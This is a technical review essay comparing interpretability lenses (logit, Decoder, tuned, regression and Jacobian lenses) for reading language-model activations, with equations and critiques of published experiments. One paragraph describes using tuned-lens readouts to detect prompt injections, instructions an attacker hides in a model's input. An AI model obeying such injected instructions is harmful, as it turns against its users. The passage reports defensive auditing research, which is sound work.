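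In recent work, the logit lens still performs poorly at earlier layers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models deliberately trained to behave in unusual ways. In a 16-layer OLMo model, the probability that the logit lens gave relevant tokens at layer 7 was at or below the noise floor in nearly every case, and the one exception was about ten times weaker than at layers 14 and 15. Yet activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) did well at both layer 7 and layer 14. This suggests that layer 7 already held much of the relevant information in a form the output layer couldn't decode, although a trained oracle may also infer some of what it reports.

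### A whole decoder in place of the output layer

Some transformers have two parts: an encoder, which turns a sentence or a recording into vectors, and a decoder, which consults those vectors as it writes the output. No residual stream runs between them, so the logit lens can't read the encoder. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, instead gave the decoder the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer $i$:

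$$\text{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the input and $f$ is the usual normalisation. As with the logit lens, nothing is fitted, and the decoder was trained only on the final encoder layer. The output is a whole sentence rather than a ranked list of tokens.

One test used small models trained to find values that make a logical formula true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For "exactly one of not-d and not-a", the readout from the third of six encoder layers gave 0 to both variables. This satisfies each negation on its own but ignores the link between them. The fourth layer's readout was correct. In a larger set of formulas, each made of two such linked pairs, the third layer's readout made the same kind of error on at least one pair in 87 percent of cases. Errors this systematic suggest that the readout reflects a real stage of the computation.

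The same experiment shows that a well-formed answer proves little. Even when given random noise, the decoder listed variables and values in the correct format and order. There are only 242 correctly formatted answers, and on average 29 percent of them satisfy a given formula. Readouts from the input vectors and the first two layers scored below 29 percent, so they were no better than picking a correctly formatted answer at random.

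The errors look more convincing in natural language. When the question-answering model Flan-T5 was given a question about the capital of Colombia, its decoder produced Bogotá from layer 12, Buenos Aires from layer 19, and Bogotá again from layer 24, the last layer. In a translation model, decoding from the first layer turned an English sentence about a man's appearance on a shopping channel into fluent French about pausing a conversation on television. For a recording about saving energy by switching off gadgets, the speech recogniser Whisper produced nothing from its first seven layers, "tornado" from layer 9, "tony i am glad you are here" from layer 14, and a nearly correct transcript from layer 15.

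This happens because the decoder is also a language model. It writes a sentence $y$ one word at a time, using both the encoder's vectors $z$ and the words it has already written:

$$p(y\mid z)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,z)$$

If the decoder can't interpret $z$, it can still predict each word from the words before it. After "i am", many continuations are likely, and each choice makes the following word easier to predict. The resulting sentence is therefore fluent, whatever the recording contained. Consistent with this, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of Whisper in which the decoder acted mainly as a weak language model.

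The fallback that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar inputs is harder to notice in a decoder that has to write a sentence. The decoder falls back on a typical sentence, which looks like an answer, while a classifier falls back on a spread of probabilities that looks uncertain.

The empty outputs from Whisper are the closest thing here to a lens that gives no reading when it can't give a reliable one. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the early layers may not be ready for transcription, or that their features may be in a form the decoder can't use. Unreadable layers don't always give empty outputs, though. The early layers of a smaller Whisper model produced single irrelevant words instead.

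Near the end of the encoder, an intermediate layer can even give better transcripts than the final layer. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, used DecoderLens to transcribe seven languages for which few recordings exist. For five of them, leaving the encoder early reduced both character and word errors. The character error rate for Javanese, for example, fell from 41.3 to 36.1 percent at layer 29 of 32. In one example, the final layer's transcript had Indonesian words in place of many Javanese ones, while layer 29's stayed closer to the sounds. So the decoder can make good use of activations it wasn't trained on. But Shim and colleagues tried only layers 24 to 32, where the mismatch is probably small, and they chose the best layer for each language using separate recordings with known transcripts,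 which amounts to fitting one number per language.

### Agreement with Patchscopes

Recent support for the logit lens comes from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, in which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when models that write out their reasoning before answering settle on an answer. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3.

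A check of the lens against Patchscopes covered 8,864 reasoning steps from three models on seven benchmarks. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate run of a language model, with a prompt designed to make the model put the activation's contents into words.

| Result | Mid-depth layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| The two methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
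| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, in that it misses answers but rarely produces false ones. The mid-depth figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because "agree" includes the steps where neither method finds the answer. If Patchscopes found the answer on 24.4 percent of steps, a lens that never found anything would produce the same column.

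The lens probably did find few answers at mid-depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80 percent of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13 percent of layers in 12 of 14 configurations. There were no steps where only the lens found the answer, but the significance of that depends on how often both methods found it. It would be impressive if both had found it on thousands of steps, but would mean almost nothing if they had done so on ten.

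The final-layer column shows that the methods also measure different things. At that layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's prediction, so the shift across layers can't explain why Patchscopes alone finds the answer on 23.8 percent of steps. Patchscopes may find an answer that is encoded in the activations but isn't what the model is about to output, and this could also explain much of the disagreement in the middle layers.

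The test also checks only one token, the correct answer. If the lens gave the wrong token "Garland" a probability of 0.9, the step would count as having no answer found. The result therefore supports trusting the lens when it finds an answer chosen in advance, but it isn't evidence about hallucinated words in a ranked list.

Answers that the lens misses can make measured alignment too low or too high, so the study shouldn't treat its figures as lower bounds on the true alignment. It reports that internal commitment and the written answer match in timing on 61.9 percent of steps. Missing a commitment after the text has stated the answer lowers that figure, while missing one before then raises it.

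An editing experiment supports the shared-coordinates idea more directly. Li and colleagues took the answer token's direction in the unembedding, $\hat d$, and subtracted it from the activation with strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

At half depth, this switched a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model between right and wrong answers on 38 percent of 60 planning problems, compared with 8 percent for a similar-sized model without the reasoning training. So the output direction can matter well before the output, at least in some models. However, Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. A strength of 1 removes the component, while 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Some outputs at the higher strengths broke down into repeated fragments of the answer token, and an equally large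 change in a random direction might also damage the output.

### A tuned lens from thirty examples

Li and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on 30 examples and compared its yes-or-no labels with the logit lens's. The labels matched 99.2 to 100 percent of the time in four combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers take this as evidence that using the unmodified output layer introduces no systematic bias.

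Thirty examples are very few for training a translator. A translator for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, has about 12.8 million parameters. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Thirty reasoning traces of 2,000 tokens each would supply 60,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth as many.

Belrose and colleagues also start every translator at the identity, which makes it exactly the logit lens before training begins. If Li and colleagues did the same and used plain gradient descent, then, ignoring weight decay, the trained translator sends an activation $h$ to

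$$Ah+b=h+b+\sum_n g_n\,(h_n\cdot h)$$

where the $h_n$ are the training activations and each $g_n$ collects the corrections from one of them. If $h$ is nearly perpendicular to all the training activations, the sum almost vanishes and only the constant $b$ separates the result from the logit lens. The translator can still move far along directions that most activations share, if training runs long enough. But thirty examples give little assurance that it has learned the right correction anywhere else.

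A well-trained translator changes the readout. Belrose and colleagues found that theirs predicted text better than the logit lens in every model they tested. Near-perfect agreement therefore suggests either that training barely changed the small translator or that the labels hide the difference. If one lens gives the answer a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.2, both are labeled "not committed". And if each lens found the answer in only 0.4 percent of cases, they would agree 99.2 percent of the time even if they never found it in the same case. A more informative check would compare the two lenses' full distributions on new text, and compare their labels only in cases where at least one lens finds the answer.

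### True or false

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran a similar check while studying whether open models can help explain closed ones. Part of their work applied the logit lens to every layer of five open models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They read out only the difference between the scores for "true" and "false":

$$s_\ell=\text{norm}(h_\ell)\cdot(w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{false}})$$

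Over the full vocabulary, the lens came within 0.1 nats of the model's final prediction only in the last one to three layers. But from about halfway through the models, the readout restricted to "true" and "false" began to separate questions whose answer was true from those whose answer was false, and different models' readouts began to agree. As a control, Chlenski and colleagues read out 256 random word pairs, such as "fun" and "new". Agreement between models on those pairs fell with depth, so the rise in agreement for "true" and "false" was specific to the task.

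Readouts at the input layer show why such a control is needed. The model answers at a position that always holds the same formatting token, so before the first layer the activation there is the same for every question. The lens still returned a substantial preference for "true" or "false", which depended on the model and not on the passage.

Chlenski and colleagues then replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses, which they initialized at the identity and trained on separate BoolQ questions. On 100 new prompts, they found no evidence that the choice of lens significantly affected their results. They call the check exploratory because it used one random seed, a few layers and different amounts of training for different models.

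Their measure also hides much of what a translator corrects. They compare models using squared correlation, which stays the same if every score is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant:

$$r^2(as+b,\,t)=r^2(s,\,t)\qquad(a>0)$$

Removing a constant bias is one of a tuned lens's main benefits, but it would barely affect this measure because the constant cancels, though only approximately because of normalisation. The second measure is how much the score changes when a sentence is deleted from the prompt, which cancels a constant before the correlation is calculated. The check therefore mainly tests whether a translator changes how the true–false difference varies between inputs.

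Researchers can make good use of an unmodified output layer by choosing one contrast in advance and comparing it with random ones. This tests for a constant preference without training anything. However, researchers have to know which words to look for, and auditors searching for unstated reasoning often don't.

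## The case for learned affine translators

An auditor who can't choose two words in advance needs the whole ranked list, so they have to correct every token's score. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns that correction from data, with a separate translator for each layer.

### A constant, then a matrix

The first repair stands in for the missing updates with a constant vector $b_\ell$, which training can adjust, instead of zero:

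$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

A constant can't fix a change of coordinates. The covariance of the activations, which drifts with depth, often changes sharply at the final layer, and in Pythia 12B two outsized coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate it. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a matrix $A_\ell$, which can shrink coordinates that are too large and turn the others towards the final layer's format:

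$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The clockwise quarter-turn that repaired the three-token example is a matrix of this kind.

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Write $p$ for the model's final prediction and $q$ for the readout. Training minimises the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ over many positions in ordinary text. Leaving out normalisation, the derivatives of that average are

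$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_\ell}=W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}[q-p],\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial A_\ell}=W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,h_\ell^\top\big]$$

and both are zero at the minimum. The first condition removes the average error, as far as the unembedding can express it. The second removes any error that is correlated with the activation. Suppose activations with a strong "spider" component tend to precede the output "eight", and the lens gives "eight" too little probability on those inputs. Then the second derivative isn't zero, and training changes the matrix until "spider" raises "eight".

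Belrose and colleagues argue that the first condition matters because researchers like to treat successive readouts as a belief that changes as evidence comes in, and a rational belief doesn't move in a predictable direction. If the readout at layer 10 assigns "the" a probability of 1 percent on average and the final prediction assigns it 4 percent, anyone could predict the rise without seeing the text.

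### Recipe and cost

The training run of 250 steps and 65 million tokens uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and a weight decay of 0.001 discourages large weights. The text comes from the model's validation data where that is available. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses this recipe, with the same number of steps and tokens, on models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters.

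For the largest GPT-2, one translator has about 2.6 million parameters, and all 48 come to about 8 percent of the model's size. Training a new unembedding for each layer would take 80 million parameters per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that these unembeddings needed more training and often gave worse predictions. Researchers need more translators if they want to read individual components as well as the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) puts a translator at roughly six places in every layer, and a full set of ordinary affine translators would then have nearly half as many parameters as the model.

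### Why the target is the model's own output

Belrose and colleagues train translators on the model's own output rather than the true next token in the text, because true labels reward a translator for learning more than the model has learned. Suppose a model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The activation identifies the country, so a translator trained on true text could learn to turn it into "Canberra". The readout would then suggest that the model had computed the right answer and suppressed it. Training on the model's own output does not reward the translator for producing "Canberra".

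Researchers sometimes train a lens on a target other than the model's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives language models sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-token probabilities researchers can calculate. It trains tuned lenses on those probabilities to test whether the activations contain structure that would help predict them. It warns that the affine map may then reveal mechanisms the language model doesn't use, and repeats the fits with the model's output as the target.

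Training a translator to match the model's final output stops it from going beyond what the whole model computes, but it can still go beyond what the model has computed by layer $\ell$. For example, if layers 30 to 40 turn "Mars" into "red", the training target already contains "red", so a translator at layer 20 can learn to do that step itself.

### Regressing one layer on another

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix by ordinary linear regression, which doesn't involve the vocabulary at all:

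$$A_{\ell}=\arg\min_A\sum_s\big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)}-h_L^{(s)}\big\|^2$$

Here $s$ runs over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. Regression needs far less compute than gradient descent on the KL divergence. The map has no constant term, although a coordinate with nearly the same large value on every input can serve as one.

In the largest GPT-2, the top token from this map matched the model's top token over 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did at layers up to 44 of 48. In the first ten layers of BERT, the top token from the unmodified output layer was almost never among BERT's own top tokens, while the top token from the map was among them in 8 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the layer and on how many of BERT's top tokens counted.

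One test sentence read "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a missing word. When applied to activations from halfway through BERT, the unmodified output layer gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while the regression's top five tokens were all years, with 2009 first. BERT's final prediction was "september". Yom Din and colleagues also checked 1,250 sets of top-five readouts by hand and judged 85.4 percent of the regression's tokens grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8 percent for the unmodified output layer. Plausibility is a weak test, because someone who had read only the words "surgery in" could reasonably guess a year.

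The regression's squared error penalizes errors in every coordinate of the final activation, including large coordinates that barely affect the prediction, and it can be small even when the top token changes. The tuned lens's KL divergence penalizes only errors that change the readout. A regression is therefore a reasonable choice when a researcher wants to estimate the later activation itself, for example to pass it on to another layer, and a tuned lens when the goal is the prediction. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) reduces the regression's parameter count by using a bottleneck of 1 percent of the activation's width. For GPT-2's 1,600 numbers, that would mean a bottleneck of 16 numbers and 51,200 parameters instead of 2.56 million.

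### Prediction gains in 2023

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on models that are small by today's standards. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a predictor gives to the actual next token. Guessing evenly among 20 tokens gives a perplexity of 20. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tested, up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Its results also varied less between independently trained models. On a BLOOM model, it still did better when both lenses kept the model's last layer as part of the decoder, so the translator corrects something that the extended logit lens doesn't.

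The result doesn't depend on attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks that carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

### Two causal tests

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens uses the same features as the model, rather than features that merely correlate with the right answer.

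**Causal basis extraction** finds the directions in the residual stream that a lens depends on most. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is the average change in its output when someone erases $v$ from the activation:

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

The erasure $r$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ with its average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero instead could remove a fixed offset that carries no information, as the logit lens does. The algorithm finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final prediction changed.

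At layer 18 of the 24 in Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of influences was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both ranked the directions in the same order. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

**Stimulus-response alignment** checks whether the lens and the model react in the same way. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced an activation's components along them with those from a different text. The stimulus $S$ is the resulting change in the lens's log probabilities, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's. The score is the cosine between them,

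$$\text{sim}(S,R)=\frac{\langle S,R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w}$$

where both changes are measured from their weighted averages, and the weights $w$ are the model's original probabilities, so that rare tokens count for little. If the swap makes the lens favour "dog" over "cat" and does the same to the model, the score is high. Alignment rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

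### Early layers: the constant does the work

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, but the two lenses' readouts differed a great deal. Removing the tuned lens's constant term reduced the KL divergence between the readouts almost to zero. The tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its better predictions came from the constant alone. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these layers.

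That claim goes slightly further than the measurement. With an identity matrix the readout is $\text{LogitLens}(h+b)$, which still contains $h$, and how much $h$ matters depends on the length of $b$. The three-token example shows this when every vector is normalised to length 4 and the activation is either $(0,4)$ or $(0,-4)$. With $b=(4,0)$, token B gets 50 percent for the first activation and 0.3 percent for the second. With $b=(40,0)$, it gets 2.7 and 1.2 percent, and token A gets at least 97 percent both times. The matrix is the identity in both cases, and the cosine between token directions doesn't depend on $b$.

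Mamba, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for input and output. Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens returned the input tokens in Mamba's earliest layers. These were poor predictions of the next word, but they changed with the text, so the lens was clearly responding to its input.

The objection's main point still holds. If the matrix is the identity, the translator only adds the same bias to every activation, so the readout uses the same coordinates as the logit lens, whose early readouts are mostly noise. It is less clear why the matrix stays at the identity. The activations may hold nothing about the answer that an affine map can use, or training, which usually starts at the identity, may stop before the matrix has moved far.

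A control in Belrose and colleagues' appendix shows that a translator can make noise look more coherent. They used both lenses to list the top words for directions in the weights of a small Pythia model, and scored each list by how similar its words were. For one set of directions from the attention weights, real weights scored 0.116 under the logit lens and randomly shuffled weights scored 0.070. Under the tuned lens, the scores were 0.167 and 0.116, so shuffled weights produced lists as coherent as those from real weights under the logit lens. A constant term in the translator that pulls every list towards the same words could cause this, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

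### Does the model guess, or the translator?

A translator's constant also complicates the conclusion of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models begin with a statistical guess and then refine it, because the constant would produce frequent tokens even if the model had made no guess. The paper applied published tuned lenses to four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top readouts were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and later layers overturned around 80 percent of those early readouts.

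The paper rejects this possibility, but its reasons are not very strong. It finds that the average probability of each token in the early readouts matches the average in the final predictions, but a trained constant alone produces this match, through the first of the two conditions above. The paper also points out that the same training doesn't make late readouts favour frequent tokens, but we would expect this if the constant dominates only where the activation provides little other information.

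A third check retrained the lens with the token "the" counting for a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most common top readout in early layers. This looks like evidence that the activations themselves favour the word, but it is hard to reconcile with a fully trained lens. If $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$'s term in the KL divergence, the best readout is

$$q_i=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

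so "the" should have lost nearly all its probability, whatever the activations held. Either the reweighting worked differently or training stopped well short of the minimum.

An experiment that doesn't use the lens gives better support for the readouts at later layers. The researchers copied an activation from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. They separately used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which valid options filled the top ranks. That layer matched the switch in behaviour in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed near the top. The middle-layer readouts therefore track a real change in what the model is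 about to say.

### Middle layers: the answer crowds out the steps

Gurnee and colleagues' second criticism is that the tuned lens predicts the model's final output so well that it can hide the intermediate steps. One of their prompts requires the model to work out that it needs a colour, that the planet is Mars, and that the answer is red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but lower in the list. The tuned lens gave the next letter for a protein sequence, and whitespace for a poem and a face drawn in text characters. It also recovered known intermediate concepts less often than either of the other lenses. Barez and colleagues agree that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sums up the criticism by calling the lens's training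 objective correlational rather than causal.

An affine map can skip ahead like this because it adds up contributions from different parts of the activation. Suppose one part indicates that the question asks for a colour and another represents Mars. The matrix can use the first to raise the scores of all colour words and the second to raise the score of "red". The sum puts "red" first, although no layer has yet combined the two facts.

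In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda explains the tendency using the example of a model that is currently representing basketball. A regression estimates what the model will represent at the final layer, so it picks up associated concepts that later layers usually compute. He describes the tuned lens as a regression between residual streams, which better fits Yom Din and colleagues' method. But his argument applies to both methods, because the tuned lens's training also rewards using anything in the activation that is linearly correlated with the output.

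### Could the 2023 tests have caught either fault?

Causal basis extraction would detect a lens that ignored its input completely, because erasing any direction would have zero influence on the readout. But a lens that barely responded to its input could pass, because Spearman correlation compares only the order of the influences. For example, influences of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 bits on the lens and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits on the model give a perfect correlation. The figure of 0.89 also comes from a layer three quarters of the way through the model, well past the early layers that Gurnee and colleagues criticise. Belrose and colleagues ran the test at other layers, but a high rank correlation there wouldn't rule out such a lens either.

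The alignment test can't penalise a constant, because the constant cancels. Ignoring normalisation, replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes the scores by

$$W_U(Ah'+b)-W_U(Ah+b)=W_U A(h'-h)$$

This is some indirect evidence for the tuned lens. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, even in early layers. The constant can't explain that difference, so the matrix may have been doing something useful there. The comparison isn't clean, though, because each lens had its own ten directions and so was tested with different interventions.

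Neither test could have detected skipping to the answer. Both compare the lens with the model's final output, so a lens that skips ahead scores well. A "lens" made of all the model's remaining layers would report the final answer at every depth and score perfectly on both tests. If a lens instead correctly read "spider" midway through the question about legs, removing the spider information would lower "spider" in the readout and "eight" in the model's output. Because these are different tokens, the alignment could be close to zero even though the lens had described the activation correctly.

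Researchers need prompts with a known intermediate step to find this fault. Gurnee and colleagues used multi-step questions of this kind and found that erasing the tuned lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output only about half as much as erasing the Jacobian lens's.

### The lens as a forecaster

Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that it does what Belrose and colleagues built it to do, which is to elicit latent predictions. Gurnee and colleagues' own data support this. In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's output at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* makes a similarly limited claim for its lenses, saying that they measure how accessible a prediction is, not which layers compute it.

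Several uses of a lens require only that it predict the model's final output. Yom Din and colleagues let a 24-layer GPT-2 stop computing once an intermediate prediction looked confident enough. With their regression, the model could skip about 3.3 layers on average and still match the full model's top token 95 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 layers for the unmodified output layer. Belrose and colleagues measured how hard an example is by counting the layers it took for the top readout to stop changing. In 8 of 11 tasks, the tuned lens's count predicted how late in training the model had learned the example better than the logit lens's count did.

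They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They recorded the probabilities of the answer options at every layer of Pythia 12B and flagged unusual patterns. On five of nine tasks, this separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. A simpler detector, which measures how far a middle-layer activation lies from normal ones and never decodes it into words, did as well or better on all but one task. So the tuned lens's success here may not depend on decoding activations into words.

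The reply is a good one for forecasting, but it doesn't help auditors looking for what the output omits. A forecast from an early layer also needs a stronger comparison than the logit lens. The natural comparison is Belrose and colleagues' first step, the logit lens with a constant and no matrix, because any improvement over it has to come from the matrix, which acts on the activation.

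## The case for translators built from the model's derivatives

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix in front of the output layer. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute the matrix from the model's derivatives rather than training it to predict anything. In the three-token example, later layers turn every activation a quarter-turn clockwise, so the derivative of the late activation with respect to the early one is that same quarter-turn. The J-lens would therefore read the early $(0,4)$ correctly as A.

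### An average over contexts

Suppose someone changes one coordinate of the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount and runs the remaining layers. The final activation changes at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the late activation changes with coordinate $j$ of the intermediate one. The J-lens uses the average of many Jacobians:

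$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average is over source positions, target positions at or after each source position, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

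A derivative from a single prompt reflects both a word's general effect and its use in that prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, slightly strengthening "spider" in the activation should make "8" more likely. In most other texts, it should make "spider" itself more likely, either immediately or a few words later. Averaging the derivatives over many prompts keeps the effect they share, so the lens can return "spider" at a layer where a translator trained on outputs would favour "8".

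The lens has no constant term, so it can't score well just by adding average token frequencies, as the tuned lens does in early layers. But it also can't remove token bias. Every readout contains the same contribution from $J_\ell\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation.

### What the fit costs

The algorithm in Gurnee and colleagues works backwards from the output, one coordinate at a time:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at every layer.
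2. Pick one coordinate of the late activation, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from the sum. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every stored activation. Tokens can't influence earlier positions, so only later positions (and the source itself) contribute.
3. Average over source positions. This gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for the remaining coordinates, then average over prompts.

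*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published code sums over later positions, whereas the formula takes an average. For prompts of equal length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have unusual statistics.

Each prompt requires one backward pass for every number in an activation, so 1,000 prompts would take 1.6 million passes on the largest GPT-2. In practice, researchers batch these passes. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published fit for a model of about 950 billion parameters, uses 250 prompts and handles 64 of the activation's numbers at a time.

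The fit needs little text, though. It uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens, compared with about 65 million for the tuned lens. A regression gets one input and one output from each position, so with 1,600-number activations it needs at least 1,601 positions to determine a slope. A single Jacobian gives all 2.56 million entries of the slope matrix at one point. When Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000, the J-lens needed only ten to recover known intermediate concepts more often than either of the other lenses, and further prompts helped only modestly.

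A translator can target a layer before the final one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. They suggest that the final layer mostly calibrates next-token predictions. Stopping early leaves some of the original mismatch, because the unembedding was trained on final-layer activations but receives an estimate of an activation from one layer earlier.

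Most other choices made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. Changing which tokens went into the average gave no meaningful improvement, though holding attention patterns fixed during the backward pass increased the effect of the lens's directions on the output. The choice of model may matter more, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the method worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

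### What slightly more of a concept would do

Nanda criticizes regression for picking up concepts that later layers usually compute, and argues for derivatives instead. A derivative measures which outputs would become more likely, on an arbitrary prompt, if the model represented a concept such as basketball very slightly more strongly. The change is too small to trigger further processing, so later associations should stay out of the readout.

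A one-dimensional example shows how a regression slope and an average derivative could differ. Let $x$ be the amount of "basketball" in an activation, with $x=0$ in 99 percent of cases and $x=10$ in the rest. A later layer adds $\max(0,x-5)$ of "Chicago", so it adds some only when "basketball" is strongly present. The derivative of this function is 0 in 99 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, so it averages 0.01. The regression line passes through $(0,0)$ and $(10,5)$, so its slope is 0.5. The regression slope therefore gives fifty times as much "Chicago" per unit of "basketball" as the average derivative.

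The same averaging can hide concepts that the activation contains. Later layers might ignore small amounts of "basketball" as interference and respond only above a threshold. The average derivative would again be 0.01, so the J-lens would barely register "basketball" even when the model uses it.

### When the derivative is a regression slope

Yan and colleagues (August 2026) show that in one important case the distinction disappears. They treat the late activation, averaged over later positions, as a function $f$ of the intermediate activation $h$. Let $h$ have a smooth probability density $p$, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $f\,p$ vanishes far from the origin, integration by parts gives

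$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right]=\int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh=-\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh=-\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_j}\right]$$

For a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $\nabla\log p(h)=-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives Stein's identity:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\Sigma^{-1}=\operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}=W^*$$

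The matrix $W^*$ is the slope of the least-squares regression. For normally distributed activations, the average derivative equals this slope, however curved $f$ is. For example, if $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, $\max(0,x)$ has derivative 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average derivative is ½, which is also the regression slope. The derivative at any one point describes only how $f$ responds to tiny changes there, but averaging the derivatives over all the points recovers the large-scale trend.

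Under these assumptions, a J-lens and a tuned lens could still differ for three reasons. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, has an intercept, and is fitted only to the current position's output. None of these involves tiny changes avoiding later processing. Nanda's explanation can therefore hold only if activations are not normally distributed, or if treating $f$ as a function of $h$ alone is flawed.

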